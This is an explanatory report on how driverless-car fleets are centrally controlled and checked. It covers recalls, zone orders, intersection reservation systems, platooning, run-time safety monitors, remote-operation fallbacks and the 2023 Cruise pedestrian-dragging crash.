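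Both recalls support the argument in part. A company can reach thousands of cars without asking thousands of drivers to change their habits, which no road safety campaign can do. But new errors keep appearing. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to a growing number of American cities, 15 so far, and that the cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. The fleet will get safer only if Waymo removes errors faster than new places reveal them, and we can't tell from the number of recalls whether it does.

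California's rules also put some pressure on companies to finish a correction quickly. Companies must send the DMV a copy of any defect report on the day they file it with NHTSA. While a recall of the driving system is open, the DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars.

### The letter of 8 July 2026

A week after California's zone orders came into force, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. The letter, NHTSA (2026), describes "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

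Morrison calls this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that does what its designers built it to do, but not well enough. He rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". In the letter, he asks developers to put their resources into the problem immediately. NHTSA will schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and he warns that the agency will use its enforcement powers against developers that don't address significant safety concerns.

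The letter is a warning and does not order a recall. It does not name any company or give the number of incidents, so it can't be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers, who also block ambulances. It also can't be evidence against California's zones, since most of the months it covers came before the zones. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, adds that the agency has begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

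Morrison says the car itself should recognise an emergency scene, without anyone's help. A zone order can keep cars away from a scene they would fail to recognise, but only once an official has sent it, so in the first minutes firefighters depend on what the car can detect and do on its own.

### Late orders and orders that don't fit

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it can be a kilometre away when the official sends the message and still enter the zone before the company has to pass on the order. The official also needs time to arrive, see the need for a zone and send the message. At the burning substation in San Francisco, a zone order from the first fire crew might have kept other cars out, but it couldn't have helped with the Waymo car already in the crew's way.

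An order that suits an area can also be wrong for a particular car in it. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped on a street, and firefighters have then laid a hose across the road behind it and parked an engine in front. The other cars on the street should follow an order to leave, but this one should stay until a firefighter moves the hose. The order may also be wrong for a car whose passenger needs to reach an address inside the zone, perhaps to collect a child.

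The law has separate provisions for dealing with a single car. Besides calling the emergency phone line, officials near the car can use a voice link to speak to the company's staff, who must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. When Waymo's hotline was jammed in December, a zone order might still have reached the company, but a car stuck at an unlit traffic signal would still have needed individual help.

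Finally, the company has to interpret the order. An official may give an intersection as the location, and the definition doesn't require a radius or a boundary. A person or software at the company then has to decide within two minutes how many surrounding streets to close to its cars. If the area is too small, cars can still block the approach roads. If it is too large, people far from the fire lose service, and the company's cars crowd the streets just outside the area.

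### Releasing an update in stages

The usual safeguard against a faulty update is staged release. Engineers first run the new software in simulation, then in test cars with safety monitors, then in a small share of the driverless fleet. If nothing goes wrong, they extend it to more cars in steps, and they can restore the previous version if a problem appears.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from frequent faults. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and an update introduces a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 miles. Sending the update to every car at once would cause about 200 errors in the first week, while sending it to 1% of the cars would cause about two.

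Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. If a fault occurs on average r times per mile, the chance of seeing it at least once in m miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rm}$$

P reaches 95% when r × m is about 3. The company therefore has to drive about 30,000 miles to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles, and about three million miles for one that occurs once in a million miles.

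| Share of the fleet with the update | Miles a week | Time to see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles | Time to see a fault that occurs once in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 1.5 weeks | 150 weeks |
| 10% | 200,000 | 1 day | 15 weeks |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 2.5 hours | 1.5 weeks |

No company will wait 150 weeks, so rare faults will reach the whole fleet unless the company finds them in simulation first. The same arithmetic applies to California's permits. An ordinary robotaxi company must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each phase before it can apply to offer commercial service. If a given error never occurs in that distance, the company can be 95% sure only that it happens less than about once every 17,000 miles.

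The calculation assumes that the company notices the fault when it happens. A crash sets off alarms, but wrongly passing a school bus without hitting anyone may not, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the press. The calculation also assumes that the fault has a chance to occur during the rollout. A company that stages an update over the summer holidays could complete every step without its cars meeting a school bus carrying children.

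California doesn't review each new version of the software. A company needs approval for specified changes, such as a new area, a new type of road or a top speed more than 15 mph higher, but not for other updates. The company mostly decides how slowly to release those. For privately owned cars, the DMV's rules encourage quick updates, because the driving system may not operate on public roads until the car has every available safety update that the manufacturer has fully validated and released.

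Staging is hardest to justify when the update corrects a known danger. If only 1% of the cars receive a fix for a school bus fault this week, the other 99% keep the fault, but sending the fix to every car tonight could also spread an error that nobody has found yet. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping each car off streets near schools when buses run until it has the update. Some parents would wait longer for a ride, but engineers would have more time to test the fix.

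## Central coordination of traffic

A fleet order limits where a car may go, but the car still decides how to deal with the vehicles around it. In traffic coordination, a central controller makes some of those decisions, such as which of two cars crosses a junction first, how fast a line of cars travels, or which of two roads each car takes. This is the strongest form of central control, and researchers have tried most of it only in simulation.

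### Booking a crossing

Traffic lights make cars in one direction wait while another has a green light, even if the junction is empty. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) proposes that each car instead use software to book the patch of road it needs, for the moment it needs it, with an automated intersection manager at the junction.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, its acceleration and braking limits, and the direction it wants to go.
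2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of n × n tiles. It simulates the car's path in small time steps and lists the tiles the car would cover at each step.
3. If another car has already booked one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager refuses. Otherwise, it books the tiles and sends a confirmation, which fixes the car's exit lane and its acceleration on the way across.
4. A car with a booking must keep to it or cancel. A refused car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a booking.

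Suppose a junction is divided into a 4 × 4 grid of 4-metre tiles. Car A comes from the south and car B from the west. Both cars are 4 metres long and travel at the speed limit of 20 metres per second. Their paths share one tile, the second on A's path and the third on B's. A car occupies a tile from the moment its front reaches it until its rear leaves.

| Request | Reaches the junction | Occupies the shared tile | Answer |
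|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 10.0 s | 10.2 to 10.6 s | Granted |
| Car B, first request | 10.0 s | 10.4 to 10.8 s | Refused |
| Car B, second request | 10.3 s | 10.7 to 11.1 s | Granted |

Car A requested the shared tile of the intersection first, so the intersection manager assigns it to A. Car B slows briefly, regains its speed and requests an arrival 0.3 seconds later. If the manager requires a gap of 0.1 seconds between cars, this is the earliest slot B can have. The delay is much shorter than the half minute B might have waited at a traffic light, but the back of A is only 2 metres clear of the tile when B enters it.

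Dresner and Stone had to add several rules before this worked reliably. In an early version, cars had to cross the junction at a constant speed. A car that had slowed down occupied its tiles for longer and slowed the next car, until the whole junction locked up. In the revised version, the manager first simulates a crossing at full acceleration, and tries a constant speed only if the car arrives at more than about 10 metres per second.

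Cars at the back of a queue could also book tiles that the front car needed. To prevent this, the manager estimates each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After refusing a car, the manager refuses every car further back in that lane until a car at least as close as the first one refused gets a booking.

At a simulated junction with three lanes from each direction and a speed limit of 90 km/h, the average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. The delay was never more than a second above the minimum, which the researchers found by letting the simulated cars drive through one another. In an earlier test with single lanes, a 2 × 2 grid added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip at a traffic level that had overwhelmed every traffic light they tried.

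The simulated traffic lights ran on fixed cycles of 10, 30 or 50 seconds, whereas many real lights adjust to the traffic, so the comparison somewhat overstates the reservation system's advantage. The simulations also had no pedestrians or cyclists.

### When a car fails halfway across

In Dresner and Stone's system, the manager plans near misses between cars crossing the junction. A car would normally brake if it were about to cross 2 metres behind another, so the driving software has to ignore vehicles it detects inside the junction. An on-board safety check might prevent many of these crossings. If a vehicle breaks down in the junction, the software ignores it too, so nothing makes the other cars avoid it.

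Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this by abruptly stopping one car at a random place in the junction and running the simulation for another minute. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped. The table gives the average number of cars that crashed, including the first, when every car was automated.

| Response to the failure | Three lanes each way in | Six lanes each way in |
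|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| Manager grants no more bookings | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Manager also sends a warning; 60% of cars receive it | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| Manager also sends a warning; every car receives it | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Refusing new bookings prevents most of the crashes, even if no car receives a warning, because a car without a booking stops at the line. The warning helps cars that already have a booking. Those that can still stop before the junction do so, while those inside it start responding to their sensors again and brake only to avoid a collision. The researchers first considered ordering every car to stop immediately, but that would have left cars standing in the junction when they could have driven out.

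When 5% of the cars had human drivers and the manager did nothing, the six-lane average fell from 90.9 to 49.3. Dresner and Stone suggest this is because the manager leaves more room around human drivers and because those drivers look where they are going. However, these runs also had only a third as much traffic, which probably explains part of the difference.

All these results assume that the crashed car reports its failure to the manager at once. In further tests, each second of delay did about as much harm as another 20% of the cars missing the warning. After five seconds, the warning had almost no benefit. The researchers also tested only cars that stop dead, and left burst tyres, stuck accelerators and failed brakes for later work.

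A manager could try to spot a failing car before it reaches a junction. Tech Briefs' *FailureNet* describes a neural network that detects control failures, perception errors and speeding from the way cars approach. It was right at least 84% of the time in a miniature city, which may not be accurate enough for a busy street. If one car in 10,000 was failing and the network wrongly flagged 16% of the healthy ones, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms for every failing car.

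### Two roads and a selfish choice

Central control can also shorten trips by deciding which road each car takes. The standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has two roads between the same two places. A trip on the wide road always takes one hour. A trip on the narrow road takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of all traffic that uses it, so it takes 18 minutes if 30% of drivers go that way.

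The narrow road never costs more than 1, so a driver who cares only about their own trip has no reason to take the other. Everyone therefore takes it, and every trip costs 1. If a share x of the traffic takes the narrow road instead, the average cost is

$$C(x) = x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2$$

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75 hours. Half the drivers now spend half an hour on the road, and the other half still spend an hour. Nobody is worse off, and the average trip is 25% shorter.

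Drivers won't keep to this split by themselves, because anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching. A driver who switches saves less time than everyone else loses in total. A controller can enforce the split by assigning drivers to roads, but a toll on the narrow road can achieve it without giving anyone orders. If drivers value the toll at half an hour of their time, the two roads are equally attractive when each has half the traffic.

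The result changes when the controller commands only some of the cars. Suppose a robotaxi company has 20% of the traffic and sends all of it along the wide road. The other 80% take the narrow road and arrive in 48 minutes, so the average travel time falls to 50.4 minutes. That is almost two-thirds of the possible gain, but the company's own passengers get none of it because they still spend an hour on the road.

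A company that wanted the shortest trips for its own passengers would send only half of its cars the long way. Its passengers' trips would average 0.95, and trips across all traffic would average 0.91. To get the rest of the gain, a city would have to order or pay the company to provide it.

If travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, average travel time is at most a third above the optimum when drivers each choose their own fastest route. Pigou's example reaches this limit, with an average of 1 instead of 0.75, so it shows the most that central routing can save in such networks. Savings on real road networks may be much smaller, and shorter trips tend to attract more drivers.

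### Why a line of cars becomes unstable

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic speed control. Short gaps let more vehicles fit on the road, and lorries save fuel because air resistance is lower. *A new platooning model for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) cites a test-track trial in which a platoon of three lorries used 14% less fuel.

Small errors can grow along a line of cars. If the first car slows by 1 km/h, the second reacts slightly late, after the gap has shrunk, so it has to slow by a little more than 1 km/h to restore the gap. The third has to slow by a little more again. If every car amplifies the change by 10%, the twentieth follower slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 km/h, and the fortieth by 45 km/h. If every car instead reduces the change by 10%, the twentieth follower slows by only 0.12 km/h. Engineers call a line that damps errors string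 stable.

A radio link lets the lead car announce its braking to all the others at once. But most designs need links with several vehicles, and an older car in the middle of the line has no link. *A new platooning model for connected and autonomous vehicles* identifies the need for several links as a burden on the communication system, especially in mixed traffic.

Human drivers also exaggerate changes of speed, which is why motorway traffic can stop and start for no visible reason. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round. In one, a stop-and-go wave had formed after 93 seconds although nothing blocked the track, and a single car with controlled speed later damped it. In some of the experiments, a trained driver rather than automation controlled that car's speed, so damping a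 wave doesn't necessarily require automation or central control.

The task is easier on the circular track than on a motorway because no other car can overtake the controlled car and every wave comes back to it.

*Optimal Formation of Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) analysed how to place several automated cars among human drivers on such a ring and concluded that the automated cars may not need to drive together in a platoon. One alternative is to spread them evenly through the traffic.

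### A hundred cars in Nashville

The largest road test of this idea was the MegaVanderTest. For five days in the week of 14 November 2022, a group of universities called the CIRCLES consortium put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) reports that they were ordinary Nissan Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s with modified speed control. All ran at Level 2, so each had a driver responsible for it.

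*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes how the consortium divided control between a central program and software in each car. The central program, the Speed Planner, dealt with congestion further down the road. It combined live traffic data from outside suppliers with reports from the test cars, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Software in the car then controlled its speed, overriding the standard cruise control and using the built-in sensors to respond to the vehicle in front.

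The researchers tried several kinds of controller in the cars, some of which followed explicit formulas. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes others that learned by trial and error in simulation before they went on the road.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes 276 cameras on tall roadside poles along 4.2 miles of the motorway. The cameras record the path of nearly every vehicle, so the researchers could see what happened to the ordinary drivers behind a test car, which the car's own records would hardly show.

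*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) says the team reported smoother traffic, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro's second-hand summary of an account by the Berkeley researchers, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars.

That would be a large effect for so few cars, but the figure applies only to traffic near the test cars. Five mornings are also a small sample, because weather and crashes change traffic from day to day and the team divided the time among several controllers. It is also unclear from the saving how much the Speed Planner contributed, because the software in the cars can damp waves without it.

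Traffic authorities can also slow all traffic by lowering the speed limit. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system on the same motorway that uses machine learning to set variable limits. The system needs no special cars, but it depends on human drivers obeying the limits.

### China's connected cities

China plans to take central coordination furthest. In January 2024 five ministries announced pilots of "vehicle-road-cloud integration", in which roadside cameras and radar, traffic signals and cars feed data to a shared computing platform, the "cloud". That July the ministries chose 20 cities and groups of cities to run the pilots until 2026.

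The plans progress from exchanging information to shared perception, and then to joint decisions and control. The equipment cities have installed mostly serves the earlier stages. A connected car may receive the timing of the next traffic light or a warning about a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, but its own software decides what to do. Control of many cars' movements by the platform is still largely a plan. A city can therefore connect thousands of traffic lights without controlling any cars, so the number of connected junctions is a poor measure of how much central control exists.

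### One controller or many

Even the reservation system is central only within each junction. Dresner and Stone rejected a single computer for a whole city because it would need enormous computing power, would be a sensitive point of failure, and would control cars in situations they can handle themselves.

Cars can also coordinate without a manager. In *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, they agree among themselves by radio who goes first. At junctions with low to moderate traffic, this brings many of the benefits of a manager without special roadside equipment. Cost was one of the motives. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) acknowledge that their earlier system needs expensive infrastructure.

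| | One manager per junction | Cars that agree among themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load | The manager checks every request | Each car does part of the work, but all must reach the same answer |
| Lost messages | A car without a confirmation waits | A car may not know about a rival claim |
| Cars and people without radio | The manager reserves space for them | Each car has to detect and predict them |
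| Roadside equipment | Needed at every junction | None |

Computing load is a minor problem at a single junction. The work grows with the square of the number of tiles along each side of the grid, so going from 24 × 24 tiles to 48 × 48 roughly quadruples it. *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions grouping tiles into larger regions to reduce the load. Other systems reserve only the points where paths cross, or admit one car at a time. In 2008 a desktop computer could already run Dresner and Stone's intersection manager and all the simulated cars in real time. Controlling a whole city's traffic would be much harder, because a change at one junction affects traffic at the next.

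The effect of a lost message depends on what the car does without it. In the reservation system, a lost request or reply delays the car but cannot cause a collision, because no car acts on a booking until it receives confirmation. If the manager fails, the junction jams but remains safe. A Nashville car that misses a new target speed still keeps its distance from the car ahead. A tightly spaced platoon is more vulnerable, because its short gaps are safe only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the cars have to widen those gaps quickly.

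Mixed traffic is the hardest of the three problems. *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage* (2025) simulates it with 100 vehicles in random order: connected automated cars, connected cars with human drivers, and ordinary cars. In random order, if 10% of cars can cooperate, only 1% of all cars can cooperate and are directly behind another that can. At 50%, the figure is 25%. Unless cooperative cars move next to each other, most of them will have no car to platoon with for years.

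The benefit also depends on how busy the road is. In the simulations in *Analysis of the impact of heterogeneous platoon for mixed traffic flow* (2024), the share of automated cars had almost no effect on fuel use at 15 vehicles per kilometre. In denser traffic, the share did affect fuel use, and the flow was already stable once 40% of the cars were automated.

Dresner and Stone accommodate human drivers at junctions by keeping the traffic lights. While a lane has a green light, the manager reserves every tile that a driver from that lane might use. Automated cars may cross on red if they have a booking. When more than about 10% of drivers are human, this system is only modestly better than ordinary lights.

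Below that share, the manager can give a green light to one lane at a time and leave the rest of the junction to automated cars. Average delays then drop sharply, but when only 5% of drivers were human, those drivers waited longer in light traffic than they would have at a normal signal. Most of the gain therefore comes when nearly all cars are automated, which is still far off with today's robotaxi fleets of a few thousand cars.

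### Does coordination prevent crashes?

Dresner and Stone estimate that automated cars with an intersection manager would cut collisions at junctions by more than 80%. They cite a report that blamed driver error for over 95% of crashes, and assume that automated cars would make no such errors. They also assume that a crash today involves only one car, while each of the remaining 5% of crashes would involve 3.23, their average for six lanes when no car receives a warning. Multiplying 5% by 3.23 gives 16% of today's total.

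In this calculation, all of the improvement comes from replacing human drivers. The manager makes the result worse, by raising the number of cars in each crash to 3.23. By the same reasoning, automated cars that waited at ordinary lights and kept normal distances would do even better. The estimate also depends on quick detection. If the manager never detected the failure, each crash would involve 90.9 cars, and the total would be about four and a half times today's. Automated cars also make driving errors, as the Waymo cars that passed school buses did.

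Smoother traffic could plausibly prevent rear-end crashes, since drivers would brake hard less often. The Nashville test was far too small to detect such an effect. Even if every car had driven 100 miles each morning, the fleet would have covered only 50,000 miles in total, and American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. Researchers could instead count sudden braking in the camera recordings, though a fall in hard braking is only indirect evidence of fewer injuries.

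The safety case for sending cars information may be better than the case for sending them orders. *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2018) argues that many junction crashes happen because someone lacks information they need, such as whether a vehicle is coming from behind an obstruction or who has the right of way. Automated cars will not fully solve this with their own sensors, but equipment at the junction can work out the missing information. This argument is based on how crashes happen and still needs a trial that counts them. Unlike a reservation system, a warning about a cyclist behind a parked lorry is useful even if only one car on the street is connected.

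## When a central order conflicts with the car's own judgement

A warning about a hidden cyclist leaves the decision to the car's software, but with an order, the designers have to decide beforehand what happens if it conflicts with the car's own sensor data. Suppose a fleet centre orders a robotaxi to clear a junction, and the car detects a cyclist in its path. Obeying could kill someone if the cyclist is real, but disobeying may hold up a fire engine for nothing if the software has mistaken a plastic bag for a cyclist. At that moment, neither the staff nor the software can determine which of them is wrong.

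### Four ways to settle it

Designers can program the car to treat a central order as advice and reject it if it conflicts with what the sensors detect. This protects a cyclist whom a careless dispatcher has overlooked. But the car also rejects good advice when its own perception is wrong, so it may stay stopped behind a plastic bag that it mistakes for a solid obstacle, even after the dispatcher tells it to proceed.

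They can instead have the car plan the crossing but wait for a person to approve it before starting. If the car does stop to ask, a dangerous crossing happens only when both the software and the person make a mistake. Waiting for approval causes delays, as it did during the San Francisco blackout.

Under a third design, the car must obey unless the order would break a limit that a simple on-board safety check enforces. The car can't refuse just because its planning software rates another route higher. The limit may be a minimum distance from other vehicles. Shi and colleagues also mention a maximum speed that depends on how close the surrounding objects are, and a block on leaving the operational design domain.

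With direct override, the person or the central system controls the car, and the on-board software cannot overrule them. This is the only one of the four options that reliably gets the car past the plastic bag. But the car also carries out every mistaken command from the person or the central software, and every command from an intruder who has broken into the system.

| Design | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through | If the link fails |
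|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the car may reject | Suggestions that the car's sensors contradict | Wrong answers the car can't check; good advice it wrongly rejects | The car continues alone or stops |
| Permission the car must await | Bad plans that a person recognises | Moves the car makes without asking; wrong approvals | The car stays where it is |
| Orders within on-board limits | Orders that bring the car too close to something it detects | Wrong orders that keep a safe distance; dangers the sensors miss | The car needs a fallback of its own |
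| Direct override | Any error by the car that a person notices in time | Any error by whoever is in control | Nobody is driving |

A car can combine these designs. If a remote assistant has meanwhile told the robotaxi at the junction to wait, a sensible ranking puts the on-board check first, because it has the most recent information about the cyclist. The assistant comes second, because they have looked at this junction and the fleet centre has not. An order to stop should not automatically override everything else, because stopping is not always safe.

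### A simple checker beside a complex driver

Engineers can't prove that a large neural network will always drive safely. Run-time assurance avoids the need for such a proof by checking the software's commands while the car is moving. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to try out new controllers on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a complex controller that performs well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that determines when to switch between them.

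The monitor has to switch to the safety controller before the danger becomes unavoidable. *Certified Control* (2021), which applies these ideas to self-driving cars, distinguishes a safe region, which contains no collisions, from a smaller recovery region inside it, where the safety controller can still keep the car safe. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 15 m/s and its safety controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 28 metres to stop. At 20 metres the car is still in the safe region, but it has left the recovery region and will crash. The monitor must therefore switch when the lorry is more than 28 metres away, to allow for its own reaction time and that of the brakes.

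Since the monitor examines only the command, it can screen an order from a fleet centre in the same way as one from the car's own software. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of screening to a team of robots and to groups of F-16 aircraft. Neural networks controlled the aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions. It also drops the usual requirement to prove the safety controller correct in advance, and checks the controller's output at run time instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one way to do without that proof, which is to let the system return at any time to the last safe trajectory it computed.

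In the original design, the guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If the operating system crashes and the monitor stops too, nothing blocks an unsafe command. Running the same software on a second computer doesn't help much either, because machine-learning components often fail in the same way at the same time, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A monitor that gets its list of nearby objects from the driving software will miss any pedestrian that software misses.

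### The minimum gap

A monitor needs a precise rule for what counts as too close. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules aim to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though it may still be in one, since a car with others on every side can't stop them from hitting it. They cover following, cutting in, right of way, places with limited visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

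For one car following another in the same direction, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during that time, and then brakes at b_rear or more. The front car brakes at b_front or less. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third term is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

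Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate by up to 2 m/s². The rear car brakes by at least 4 m/s² and the front car by at most 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 14.06 \approx 25.7 \text{ metres}$$

If a central controller orders the rear car to close the gap to 15 metres, the check rejects the order. At that distance, the cars would collide at about 33 km/h if the front car braked as hard, and the rear car responded as slowly, as the formula allows.

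The gap can also shrink without any order, for instance when the front car slows. The rear car then has its half second to respond, after which it must brake at a rate of at least 4 m/s² until the distance is safe again. If the rear car is standing still, it must not set off. The car can make this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and follow the strictest result, which helps keep the check simple.

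The formula's result is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap should be 28.5 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their guarantee fails when someone brakes harder than the formula allows. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover every case, but it would increase the gap to almost 40 metres, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the formula's values.

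A platoon needs different values. If both cars are certain to brake at exactly 6 m/s² and a radio link cuts the response time to 0.1 seconds, the formula gives a gap of 2 metres, so the order to close to 15 metres would pass the check. Whoever can change these values therefore controls the check. If the fleet centre can change them remotely, one bad message could remove the protection from every car, so the values need stricter protection than ordinary orders.

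### What a distance check can't know

A distance check can determine whether the car has room to stop, but not whether a traffic light is red. It therefore can't correct a remote assistant who gets such a fact wrong, as happened with the San Francisco red light that Koopman reports and the school bus in Austin.

An on-board check can still make such a mistake less dangerous. Near a stopped bus, a rule about limited visibility could cap the car's speed at 15 km/h in case a child steps out. With the response time and braking used above, and no acceleration, the car would stop in just over 4 metres, compared with 21 metres from 40 km/h. To prevent the mistake itself, the car needs a second source for the fact, such as a radio message from the traffic signal.

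### When the link fails

If a remote driver's connection drops, nobody is driving the car unless an automated system on board can take over at once. The simplest fallback is to brake in a straight line until the car stops. Losing the connection to a remote assistant does not leave the car without a driver, because the automated driving system is still driving.

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), Brettin, Braun and colleagues tested that fallback in the simulation described earlier. They used drone recordings of a straight city street to create about 186,000 starting scenes, each with one vehicle behind another. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision. Each range covers two models of the rear driver's behaviour.

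| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |

A driver who sees brake lights for no visible reason may well react slowly. But these percentages aren't crash rates, because Brettin and colleagues didn't model how often links fail or how often someone follows closely, and many of the scenes are successive moments from the same pair of vehicles. The simulation does show that a collision is plausible, which is enough to reject the assumption that braking is harmless.

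Braking gently protects the driver behind but puts whoever is in front at greater risk. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 28 metres at the higher braking rate and 56 metres at the lower one, with nobody steering. Automatic emergency braking doesn't solve the problem, because it only reduces the harm from an imminent collision and can't steer the car along a bend. Researchers in Munich have proposed that the remote driver always keep a "free corridor" ahead, in which the car can stop by itself. That doesn't help the vehicle behind, and a pedestrian can still step into the corridor from behind a parked van.

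In their later paper on teleoperation, Brettin and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would allow remote operation only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the link. They would prefer that a dedicated system, separate from the automated driving system, bring the car to that condition. The developer would not have to show that the mobile network never fails, which is probably impossible. The drawback is that companies often want remote help in the places their automation can't handle. Under this rule, a remote driver shouldn't take a car through a construction site if nothing on board can stop it safely there. The paper presents the rule as a concept and doesn't test it on the road.

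A car may also lose its link while central orders are in force. It seems safest for the car to obey restrictions, such as a closed area, until they expire, but to treat any unused permission as cancelled, because a junction that was clear when the assistant gave permission may have filled up since.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A car with a working link can still do serious harm by moving before anyone has answered. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the best-known case from two partly redacted reports that the robotaxi company Cruise commissioned.

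At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian crossing against the signal passed through the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi, which was travelling at about 18 mph. The robotaxi could have avoided her by braking the moment she re-entered its lane, but it braked about half a second later. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

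The car was right to stop, but its software had misread the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after coming to rest, the car set off again towards the side of the road to reach a minimal risk condition, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never recognised that somebody was under the car. She survived with severe injuries.

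A distance check that relied on the software's list of objects wouldn't have prevented this, because the woman was no longer on the list. Waiting for permission might have prevented it. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, and they saw her land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation and keeping a safety driver in the car as ways to avoid the dragging.

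Human approval isn't a perfect safeguard either. The remote assistance centre had described the crash as minor, and Cruise kept that classification for about two hours. But an assistant who had seen those images and had to decide whether the car should move would at least have had reason to ask where the pedestrian was.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars clear the lane so quickly because robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. He would accept a short obstruction after any collision, and would not let a car move until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who may be underneath it.

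California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. By then the dispute was as much about Cruise's openness with regulators as about its engineering. The department said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the federal regulator. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles.

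### Once the car has stopped

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but in other places staying put is more dangerous than moving. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what should happen after a car has reached its minimal risk condition, a question that most rules and earlier research don't cover. It lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a failed power supply, a fog bank and a passenger who grabs the controls. The operator needs to know the reason, because a car that stopped for fog can drive once the fog lifts, but one with damaged steering can't.

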